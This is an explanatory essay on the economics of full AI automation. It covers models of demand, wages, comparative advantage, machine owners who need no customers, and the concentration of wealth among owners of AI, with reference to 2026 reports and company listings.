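If a range of 1 stands for 300 kinds of product, a 50% tax widens the range to 400 kinds. The luxury firm sells nothing without the tax and would prefer a rate of about 46%, just high enough for people to afford its product. But owners as a class lose at every rate above zero, because paying people so that they can buy your products amounts to giving some of the products away. At 50%, owners pay 0.33 in tax, which comes back to them as sales, but half of that money is spent making the extra goods. They get 0.17 back as profit and are 0.17 worse off.

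In Saint-Paul's model, the reasoning in the story that Henry Ford paid his workers well so that they could buy his cars applies only to some owners. If a single luxury maker could set the tax, it would choose a rate that brought its customers back. If the government couldn't collect that much, the luxury maker might prefer to block AI and keep the skilled staff in work. If owners competed for influence by paying politicians, makers of necessities would outbid the others and the tax would be zero, because owners' combined profits are highest with no tax. But if owners also value running a business for its own sake, the makers of luxuries, who would lose their businesses, might pay enough to get AI blocked.

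This model describes less than full automation, because people still earn money from unskilled work. When l is zero, the formula gives a range of zero at any tax rate, because people's only spending money comes from a tax on profits, and firms can earn those profits only by selling to the same people.

Saint-Paul also ignores what the owners buy, because they are so few that they make up a negligible part of the market for any one good, even though they buy an unlimited range of goods. This is reasonable for studying who buys bread or cars, but it leaves out the possibility that owners would use their machines to make things for themselves.

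### An owner who sells nothing

Suppose a self-sufficient owner has 100 machines, and each makes half a machine's worth of goods a year. Together they make 50 machines' worth. The owner uses 10 of those units for houses, food, yachts or anything else, and turns the other 40 into new machines. Ten old machines wear out during the year, so the owner ends it with 130 machines, 30% more than at the start, without selling anything to anyone else.

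| Year | Machines | Output during the year | Owner's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 371 | 186 | 37 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 689 | 138 |
| 20 | 19,005 | 9,502 | 1,901 |

The owner could also choose not to grow. Replacing worn-out machines takes only 20% of output, so the owner could use 40 units a year and keep 100 machines indefinitely. With or without growth, the owner pays no wages and collects no revenue, so doesn't need a mass market.

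In Saint-Paul's model, the profit from a machine is whatever customers pay above the cost of production. This owner instead gets the machine's output itself. National accounts would record most of that output as investment, which counts towards total output just as household spending does. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) makes the same point about an economy without people, where demand would consist only of firms' investment.

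History seems to count against the idea that owners of AI could do without customers, because investment booms that outran consumer demand have ended badly. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* argues that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and that so far it has needed people to turn new products into further growth. Cars, for example, raised productivity in other industries mainly by letting people travel. If AI could invent things and spread their benefits from industry to industry, companies might keep earning returns by trading mostly with one another.

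In *When AIs become consumers*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff (2025) imagines AI agents as the new customers, earning cryptocurrency for their work and spending it on energy, memory and processing power. If the owners of AI also own these agents, the payments just move money between the owners' companies. With or without the payments, the machines' output goes into running and building machines.

The example assumes that the thousandth machine is as productive as the first. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a similar result in a model where AI can do all economically valuable work. In that model, output grows in proportion to computing power and labour, and the growth comes from computing power. The example also depends heavily on how fast machines can copy themselves. A machine that produces half a machine's worth of output a year takes two years to make its replacement. If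 it took ten, all output would go to replacing worn-out machines, and the owner would have nothing to live on.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a more general condition, which it calls automation break-away. Workers matter to automation partly because their savings help to pay for it. Break-away comes when income from machines and artificial labour can finance further automation without any saving from wages. Because this condition concerns saving and investment rather than a particular level of technology, it depends on how much owners reinvest as well as on what their machines can do.

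### Whether output would shrink

The claim that everything would collapse became briefly famous in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo written as if in June 2028. Citrini, an investment research firm, called it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace office staff with AI, spend part of the savings on more AI, and then need even fewer staff. One typical company's spending on employees falls from $100 million to $70 million, while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so firms that sell to consumers earn less and cut costs by buying more AI. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

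In Citrini's scenario, by June 2028 American unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and labour's share of income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. The companies that build AI still do well. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. The damage is large because the jobs that disappear are well paid, and the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending. It also takes time to appear, because people who lose such jobs can live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back.

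Citrini published the memo over a weekend, and American shares fell on the Monday. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". The jobs figures showed little sign of what the memo described. In June, Imas told Patel that any effect of AI on employment was hard to see, even in software, apart from slower growth in hiring of junior developers.

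Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Then machines take over the groves, and the workers earn nothing. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so the island produces 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000.

In a numerical version, total spending is a fixed amount that households spend whatever they earn, plus part of their income. Workers spend 90p of each additional pound and owners spend 20p. At the start, workers receive 60% of income, the fixed amount is 38 and output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Lower prices lead people to buy more, but they already have most of what they want, so the fixed amount rises only to 40. Households as a whole now spend 23.5p of each additional pound, down from 62p, and output falls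 to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

This result depends on people finding very little more to buy. When the fixed amount rises only from 38 to 40, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below 57%, so even a small shift of income to owners reduces output. If the fixed amount doubled, output would fall only once labour's share dropped below 6%. If it slightly more than doubled, output would rise even if workers received nothing. Trammell's argument about new inventions therefore matters here too, because the more AI adds to the things rich people want, the less likely demand is to collapse.

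The model also leaves out investment, so money that owners don't spend drops out of the economy. Imas adds investment, starting at 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to rise to more than half of output. If it stayed at 15%, output would fall to about 37. Imas thinks such a rise is unrealistic unless many more profitable uses for the money appear. Machines that build machines would be one, and the owner in the earlier example reinvests 80%. Full automation would leave the fewest people with wages to spend, but it would also give owners the most to invest in. A slump seems more likely before that point, when AI can do office work but firms can't quickly turn the savings into new factories and power stations.

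Imas told Patel that output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also failed to invest the rest. Trammell's first reaction to the essay was that it was "pretty dumb" because these conditions were so implausible. Imas replied that the essay's point was to show how implausible they were. Patel found it hardest to believe that people with such capable AI wouldn't want to build more data centres to run it. In *Alex Imas*, an episode of the podcast empiricrafting, the economist Seth Benzell asked whether a rich person with perfect virtual reality might want nothing else. Imas thought people would still want the approval of real people and things that others couldn't have.

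Economists who replied to Citrini mostly made one of three arguments, which are not equally strong:

- **Production creates income.** The economics blog post Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI owners can't earn billions from a flood of goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy plenty of them, because the revenue has to come from somewhere. This is a good answer to Citrini, whose companies sell to the public. It doesn't apply to owners who sell to each other or who sell nothing.
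- **The winners spend what the losers don't.** Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, couldn't think of a case in which new technology wiped out an industry and caused a general crisis in the process. The economist Paul Krugman allowed one exception, in which the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but saw no evidence for it. Citrini's nearest answer is the $13 trillion American mortgage market, which rests on salaries that lenders expect to last.
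- **Too much would have to go wrong at once.** Fortune (2026) reported on a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, and Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes its list of conditions for a lasting fall in demand. AI would have to spread much faster and replace nearly all labour, computing power would have to grow without constraint, governments would have to do nothing, and investment would have to absorb almost none of the savings. Someone who expects full automation already accepts the first three. But it is hard to see how computing power could grow like that without a great deal of investment.

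Fornaro and Wolf (2026) make the most careful case for a slump in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend all their wages, while owners also like holding wealth for its own sake. When AI takes over more tasks and policymakers don't react, consumers spend less. Firms expect weak sales and cut investment, so unemployment rises even though productivity has gone up. But if the central bank cuts interest rates far enough to keep everyone in work, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' spending follows, because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

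Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. Early on, firms will keep their staff only if real wages fall, and because employers rarely cut cash pay, this happens through higher prices. Later, spending could be so weak that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which central banks struggle to set. They don't predict a slump, and they argue that policy may determine whether a slump or a boom follows. Their remedy relies on some tasks being ones that only people can do, so it offers little guidance on full automation.

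Output could also fall more slowly, through a process Imas takes from *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues. In that model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's equipment. As software lasts longer, the economy needs fewer new coders, so wages and saving fall. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less physical capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. The decline happens because investment depends on workers' savings, which would no longer be true in an economy that had reached automation break-away.

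Given these arguments, a permanent collapse of output is unlikely under full automation, though a slump on the way there is possible. Individual firms have much less protection. A supermarket chain could fail while total output grew, if the owners of the new output didn't shop there. Mao suggests watching for falling household consumption as a share of output, together with rising profits from sales between businesses. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises the milder concern that consumption could be weaker than expected from productivity figures if the people who gain from AI save more of their earnings than the people it displaces.

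### What still ties owners to other people

Unlike the owner of the 100 machines, AI companies today need customers to pay their bills. Until late 2025 the largest of them paid for new data centres almost entirely out of past profits, according to Liberty Street Economics. AI companies also need other companies to make their chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has its own suppliers. People still build the power stations and wire up the data centres. If an AI can write software but can't mine copper, its owner still depends on the people who mine it and on everyone else who helps to supply the data centre.

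Better robots would remove much of that dependence, but not the part that comes from needing materials. Suppose each new machine in the earlier example needs copper worth a tenth of the machine, and somebody else owns the mine. To build 40 machines, the owner has to trade 4 units of output, or 8% of the total, to the mine's owner, who becomes a customer. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, mines may not be able to keep up with the demand for copper. If copper became five times as expensive, the same 40 units of investment would build only about 29 machines. Growth would slow to about 19% a year, and the mine's owner would receive 29% of everything the machines made. Land and electricity could become bottlenecks in the same way. The Marginal Revolution post on aggregate demand suggests that regions with energy and data centres might be the ones to grow rich.

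An owner who had bought the land and the mine would still need permission to use them. Governments issue the permits for mines, power lines and data centres, and their laws reserve some work for people. Imas pointed out to Patel that a lawyer also takes responsibility for the advice, and that licensing rules can keep people in a job even if a machine could do it better. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because political systems that AI runs more efficiently would probably outcompete the others. Patel added that people might become hard to fit into production at all, even if they worked for very little, because one slow or unreliable human step could hold up a process built around AIs that think thousands of times faster.

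Ownership also depends on other people. Mao points out that owning a company through its shares works because people agree that it does. An owner whose machines supplied every material need would still rely on courts and police to keep others from taking the machines, unless the machines could prevent that themselves.

These ties give a strong position to people such as the owners of mines and power stations or the officials who decide on permits, but they do much less for someone who has only their work to offer. Owners of AI might still hire that person because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. But the principle doesn't determine how much the job would pay.

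## What people without AI or capital could live on

Someone who owns no AI, shares or land lives mainly by working. If machines could do every job for less, that person could still work for whatever someone would pay, trade with other people in the same position, or live on what the owners of machines gave away, directly or through taxes.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A person's comparative advantage is whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, so even someone who is worse than a machine at everything has one. Economics blogger Noah Smith's post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example. An AI doctor uses one unit of computing power for an hour's appointment worth $1,000, but the same unit would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200, and anything else she could do is worth much less.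 They produce the most, $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. If the AI saw the patient, the total would be $1,000 plus the little she could make elsewhere.

Her pay, however, depends on what the AI's time is worth in its other uses. Suppose owners build so much computing power that AIs finish all the $2,000 engineering jobs, and the best remaining use of a unit is worth $5. If five appointments with her do a patient as much good as one with the AI, nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour. Trade with her still benefits both sides, and she still has a job, but she can't live on $1 an hour.

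Smith doesn't expect the value of AI's time to collapse like this. The more AI produces, the richer people become and the more they spend, which raises the value of AI's best uses. But he accepts that this protects wages only while AI runs short of something people don't need, and he suggests chips. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, although energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. If AI runs short of energy or land, its owners can outbid people for them. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he called this the real economic danger and favoured laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use.

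In Restrepo's general version of the doctor's problem, once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that this limit might be high because AI won't be ahead of people by the same margin in every task. An AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. By Restrepo's rule, a person could then earn at most a thousandth of the AI's hourly cost as an engineer, but up to half of it as an economist. Pay therefore depends on the task in which AI's lead is smallest.

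According to Tabarrok, engines were about 100 times better than horses at every task, so horses had no comparative advantage in any of them. Horses also couldn't drive tractors, whereas farmers with tractors still make a living even though food has become far cheaper. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them than before the car. *On comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this comparison and concludes that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

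Tabarrok doesn't claim there is such a law either. He says that wages could fall even as people produced more, if the price of what they made fell faster. He worries most about fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities, which would take many jobs without adding much to growth.

### A thousand times as many workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that land or energy would eventually hold wages down. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. A simplified version of the argument uses this formula:

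output = A × land^0.3 × workers^0.7

A is again the level of technology. Workers include AIs, each counted as the number of people it could replace. A worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is 0.7 × A × (land / workers)^0.3. If land stays fixed and AI multiplies the number of workers by 1,000, that multiplies the wage by 1,000^(−0.3), or about 0.13.

| Effective workers (start = 1) | Technology (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 100%) |
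|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 126 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,259 | 126% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 158,000 | 16% |

In the second row, a person who earned £15 an hour would earn about £1.90, while the economy would produce 126 times as much. A tenfold improvement in technology would bring the wage back to slightly above its original level, but another thousandfold increase in AI would push it down again. Offsetting each thousandfold increase in workers takes roughly an eightfold improvement in technology.

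Barnett thinks that for many years technology could raise wages faster than additional AIs lower them, because AIs would also do research. He doesn't think this could continue forever. Even at 1% growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows down, additional AIs will lower wages, as additional people did in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution.

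In those societies wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hungry populations shrank and labour became scarce again. AI would remove this floor, because employers would never have to pay more than it cost to power an AI that did the same work. Barnett expects that to be less than the cost of the food a person needs.

Wages might also fall early on if AIs multiplied faster than the factories and railways they worked with, because scarce equipment would hold wages down much as scarce land does in the formula. The world's computing power has been doubling every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge effort and a slow series of permits. Taking both possibilities into account, Barnett guessed in January 2025 that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

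The size of the fall depends heavily on the 0.3 in the formula, which is also the share of income that goes to landowners. If that share were 0.05, roughly what natural resources other than urban land earn today, the same thousandfold increase in workers would lower wages to 71% of their original level, and technology would need to improve by only about 40% to offset this. But 5% may be too low for an economy full of data centres, since land and energy could take a larger share as they became harder to replace. The risk to wages would be greatest if AI needed a great deal of something that nobody could make more of.

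### When free work costs too much

In the doctor example, dividing the work between her and the AI takes no extra time or effort. Real firms have to hand work over, check it and wait for it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this extra time and effort can lead firms to give AI even the steps in which people have the comparative advantage.

In one model, a person checks the AI's work at the end of each run of AI steps. Giving a step in the middle to a person splits the run in two and adds a check. If an AI can do that step for £3, a person would do it for £2, and the extra check costs £2, then using the person costs £4 in total. The firm would hire the person only for less than £1.

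Demirer and colleagues also compared their model with descriptions of real business processes and with data on how people use AI. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when AI also did the steps around them. This evidence comes from today's firms, where people still do the checking, so it doesn't measure what a person would earn after full automation. It does show that a person who is relatively good at a step can still lose it to AI.

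Mistakes can cost even more than checking. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model products whose quality is found by multiplying together the quality of every step. Suppose a product worth £10,000 takes ten steps, machines get each step right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the product. About 99% of the products will work. If a person takes over one step and gets it right 95% of the time, only about 94% will work. The firm would lose nearly £490 per product on average, so it would turn the person down even if they worked for nothing, unless using the machine for that step cost more than that.

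Trammell told Patel that the same model may help explain why firms haven't automated more so far. An AI that does nine-tenths of a job slightly worse than a person can spoil the whole job, so the firm leaves all of it to the person. Once machines are more reliable than people, firms would have the same reason to leave the whole job to machines. Tabarrok is more hopeful, because people have already found ways to work alongside fast assembly-line robots and warehouse machines. Those systems had to accommodate human workers because they couldn't run without them.

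The costs of fitting human workers into automated production matter much less for jobs that can be done separately, such as haircuts, or for jobs that customers specifically want a person to do.

### Trading without the machines

If the machine economy offered people very little, they might try to do without it. People who baked, taught, built and nursed for one another before AI could presumably still do so afterwards. Restrepo uses this idea to prove that workers as a group can't lose from full automation.

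In a competitive economy, AI couldn't cut the combined pay of a representative group of workers from £500,000 a week to £300,000. If it did, they could set up what Restrepo calls a no-AGI zone, work as they did before AI and produce £500,000 a week again. The rest of the economy would lose only the £300,000 of output that they now add, so total output would rise. That is impossible, because a competitive economy already arranges work in the way that produces the most. Workers with particular skills could still lose while others gained.

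The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. A real zone would also need land, energy and tools, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. A family renting five hectares, for example, might grow £10,000 of food a year and need £6,000 to live on, so it could pay at most £800 a hectare in rent. If a company offered £5,000 a hectare to cover the land with solar panels for a data centre, the landlord would make more money by evicting the family. A family that owned the same five hectares could keep farming, or lease them out for £25,000 a year.

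Restrepo replies that even if land stayed scarce, the combined income from work and land would rise, and people own land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a group, and of a family that owns its farm, but it doesn't help tenants.

On Noahpinion, Smith describes earlier cases of competition for resources. Cars replaced horses even though feed became cheaper, because horses needed stables on city land and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing crops for sale to distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

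AI might ease the shortage as well as cause it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and machines can work in deserts where nobody could farm. Smith thinks most governments would step in before AI owners priced people out of food. The zone would then depend on government protection, though its members would still earn their own living.

A human economy would also lose money to the machine economy. Patel pointed out to Imas and Trammell that people who sell services to one another will still want machine-made goods, while there is no demand for human baristas in an economy of machines. If people spend 30p of every pound on machine-made goods and sell nothing in return, less than 3p of each original pound will still be circulating among them after ten rounds of spending.

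People without AI or capital could still trade with one another, even if their money tended to flow to the machine owners. They could use their own currency. It would lose value until they bought no more from the machine owners than they sold to them. They could go on growing food and cutting hair, but they could afford very little machine-made medicine. At best, a separate economy would give them about the standard of living they would have had without AI, provided they kept enough land and energy.

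### A small share of a very large output

Owners of AI wouldn't have to give away much to do better than that for everyone. If output were 100 times today's, 1% of it would equal everything the world now produces. Patel puts the world economy at about $100 trillion, so that 1% would give each of 8 billion people about $12,500 a year, or $50,000 for a family of four. In the second row of the earlier table, where wages fall to 13%, 1% of output is worth about 14 times all human wages combined. Barnett limits his forecast to wages because people could live well on dividends, welfare payments and charity even if their pay wouldn't cover food.

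But the money would buy much more of some things than of others. In the same formula, landowners collect 30% of output, so 1% of output could rent at most a thirtieth of the land. That might still be plenty if machines could grow a lot of food in little space. If land's share of income stayed at 5%, the same 1% could rent a fifth of the land. Where land was scarce, owners might have to give food or farmland instead of cash, or governments might have to reserve land for people.

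Gifts are also cheap only after output has grown. If an AI that costs £48,000 a year replaces a clerk who earned £50,000, it saves £2,000, far too little to replace the clerk's pay. If the AI costs £500, it saves £49,500. Patel asked whether AI could spend years putting people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely, because technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make output grow quickly.

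Imas was more worried about a slow decline. Telephone operators gradually lost their work to machines between about 1920 and 1940, even though the technology already existed. Most found other jobs, but at lower pay and often with too little work. Governments can hand out money quickly in an emergency, as they did in the pandemic, but they might never see a gradual loss of good jobs as an emergency.

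### Whether abundance would settle the matter

Some people expect machines to produce so much that it won't matter who owns them. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports a September interview in which Musk predicted "universal high income", meaning a high standard of living for everyone instead of a basic one. He said robots would teach, look after children and elderly parents, and build a castle for anyone who wanted one. He expected a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade, though according to Fore he has repeatedly pushed back his dates.

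To get there, Musk proposed in an April post that the government send everyone cheques. He argued that this wouldn't cause inflation because the supply of goods would grow faster than the supply of money. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* reports that another user asked who would get the penthouse if everybody had a billion dollars, and Musk answered that everyone could have one.

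People without AI or capital may have plenty of the things that machines can copy. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk*, Musk said at a White House event on 29 September that AI and robots would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room could get. Better care for one patient needn't mean worse care for another. But robots can't give everyone a penthouse overlooking the same park, because there is only so much space around it.

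In the model in Song's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), if people spend less on machine-made goods as those goods get cheaper, they use the savings to bid up the price of things in fixed supply. Each person's share of those things depends partly on spending power and partly on how much of them the person already owns. In a version that weights the two equally, someone with average spending power who owns none of them gets half the average share.

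In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay forecasting extreme inequality, the technology writer Ben Thompson argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so he questions why it would matter who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine AI that powerful still obeying its owners under the property laws of 2025. He would expect people's ideas about property to change as abundance arrived.

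Thompson thinks the remaining worry is mostly envy. His first flight, at about ten, amazed him and even gave him some status in his small Wisconsin town, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and feel poor beside strangers on private jets, despite having technology that the richest person fifty years ago couldn't have bought. Thompson argues that if people remain human enough to envy one another, they will also still want one another's company and work.

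Thompson is probably right that some of the objection to inequality is envy, and that people could be very comfortable without owning robots. But robots that can make everything for everyone will do so only if the people who control them want that or can be forced to allow it. A self-sufficient owner would have no commercial reason to provide for others. Property rules might well change, but the new rules could favour whoever held the most power at the time.

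The other objection is that people would come to depend on the gifts. Imas told Patel that people can now earn income from their own labour. If they couldn't, and relied on a cheque for basic needs, it would matter a great deal who was in power. He called that arrangement "really dangerous". Someone could take office and stop the payments, and people would have no work to fall back on. Imas saw less danger in giving people shares, because they would then own property instead of waiting for a payment.

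A gift that cost the giver only 1% of output would be easy to keep up, and a giver who cared at all about other people might never stop. But the recipients would have very little to bargain with. They could still vote or protest against a cut, but they couldn't threaten to strike. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas after full automation it would carry on.

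## How wealth could concentrate among the owners

If nearly all income came from owning machines, incomes would be about as unequal as ownership, which in the United States is already much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel write that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares at all in 2022.

The richest 1% of American households now hold 32.5% of household wealth, and the poorest half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top share was 22.5% in 1990 (The Spokesman-Review, *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*) and is now the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. Piketty, who uses a different method, puts it at nearly half in 1928 and 1929, so the share has fallen a long way in the past.

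How much people gain from automation would also depend on what they own. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually all or part of their own home. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building and its closeness to other people. Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of either, because a house in Kansas City is no use for making robots and very rich people won't want it as a luxury. They expect companies to gain a lot of value.

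Something similar has happened on a small scale during the recent rise in share prices. *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times, reports that the richest 0.1% of households became 40% wealthier in three years, while the bottom 90% gained 20%. The economist Moritz Kuhn told Bloomberg that inequality had become "a race between the housing market and the stock market". A stock market crash would reverse some of this increase in inequality.

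If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the American Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. But richer people hold a larger share of their wealth in companies, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the income coefficient could reach about 0.95.

### What would stop the gap from growing

Inequality would stay at that level, without getting worse, under four conditions:

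- Everyone pays the same tax rate.
- Nobody's wealth suffers a shock, such as a war or a reckless heir.
- Everyone saves the same fraction of their income.
- Everyone earns the same return on their savings.

The rich have generally saved more and earned more on their savings, which tends to widen the wealth gap. Higher taxes on the rich would narrow it, and large shocks have usually narrowed it too, since people with the most property have the most to lose.

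Suppose machines return a third of their value each year after accounting for wear. One owner reinvests 90% of that income, so her fortune grows by 30% a year. Another reinvests 75%, so his grows by 25%. If she starts out ten times as rich as he is, after 50 years she is about 71 times as rich (10 × (1.30 / 1.25)^50). The table compares this with a slower economy in which both owners reinvest the same shares of their income as before, but machines return only 6.7%.

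| Years | Her fortune relative to his, machines return 6.7% | Her fortune relative to his, machines return 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 15 times |
| 25 | 13 times | 27 times |
| 50 | 16 times | 71 times |
| 100 | 26 times | 505 times |

Habits that make little difference over a lifetime in a slow economy could make a large difference in a fast one. At 25% a year, the poorer owner's fortune would be about 70,000 times as large after 50 years, if land and energy didn't run short first. But his share of the two owners' combined wealth would have fallen from 9% to a little over 1%.

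Rising wages have limited how much wealth could concentrate among owners, but Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear once machines no longer need workers.

Piketty thinks the rich save more because subsistence takes up less of their income. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since saving keeps rising with income even among people far above subsistence. Their argument requires only that some people keep saving more than others, whatever the reason.

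Owners who save at the same rate can still end up with unequal fortunes if they take different risks. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment to maximise a fortune's long-run growth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to return nothing or three times the stake. Someone who stakes everything each time has the highest average winnings, but will almost certainly end up with nothing. Someone who stakes half their fortune will either double or halve it, so one win and one loss leave them where they started. The Kelly stake is a quarter of the fortune. A win then multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so 50 wins and 50 losses make it about 360 times as large. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly this way would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

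### Investments that small savers can't buy

Rich people can earn higher returns partly because some investments have fixed costs. If £1 million of research can find an investment that returns two percentage points more, a £1 billion fund gains £20 million a year from it, while a person with £10,000 would gain £200. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010. AI might make good financial advice cheap, but a larger budget could still buy better advice.

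*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a computer model to simulate the transition. The largest fortunes in the model arise because some people persistently earn higher returns than others. The model assumes these differences, which Fagereng and colleagues documented in 2020, so it illustrates where they could lead but doesn't test whether they would survive automation.

Trammell and Patel are most concerned about private companies. Much economic growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are still private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A common explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in its technology and ideas. Outsiders find these hard to assess, and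 a firm that explained them publicly could lose its advantage. Small investors who can't do their own research will therefore offer less for the shares than large investors who can.

Extreme inequality could reinforce the trend of companies staying private. Going public is expensive, and firms do it to reach more investors. Trammell and Patel think that if a few people held nearly all the money, few companies would bother going public "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

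Two very large listings in 2026 let the public buy shares in companies that develop AI. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in June, and the listing made Elon Musk the first trillionaire. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record, and could soon join the Nasdaq-100 share index, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Funds that track the index would then buy its shares for ordinary savers. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

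But Anthropic's listing spread its ownership only a little. It sold about 7% of the company, which was worth around $1.1 trillion at the offer price. It set aside up to 20% of those shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so they could have bought at most about 1.5% of the company. The seven founders own about 10% (The Korea Times, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*) and hold 50.1% of the votes. Earlier investors had already received the gains from the company's growth to a trillion dollars. These included Amazon and Google, each with a stake worth more than $100 billion, so anyone with shares in those companies already owned a little of Anthropic.

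Patel suggested that there may have been a brief period, from the creation of index funds until about five years ago, when anyone could make their savings grow with the economy by buying the whole market. But Trammell told him in June that this was still "not that hard", since private companies make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies. Trammell expects it to get easier over the long run, because AI could help with the disclosure work that deters firms from listing, make their technology easier to value, or pool many small savings into one large investment. Both still doubted that the rich would lose their advantage entirely.

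The 2026 listings support Trammell's view that ordinary savers will be able to buy into AI companies, but they don't help people who have no savings to invest.

### Founders, heirs and trusts

New companies also make some founders and early employees rich, so the gains don't all go to people who were already the biggest investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI does the work of entrepreneurs. The owner of an AI that founded a company would collect what a human founder earns today.

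Inheritance would matter much more. At present people save from their wages, so many own something by retirement even if their parents left them nothing. Without wages, a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, and a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had, how much of it they passed on and how many children shared it.

Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that let heirs receive an income but stop them from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow similarly. American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 30% could still grow by about 25%.

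Large fortunes have usually not lasted, because heirs have spent them and foundations have given them away. Patel adds that investing in the whole economy used to be hard. A small fraction of the companies of a century ago account for most of the value today, so a family that missed them would have fallen behind. He thinks the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires by now if they had held an index fund.

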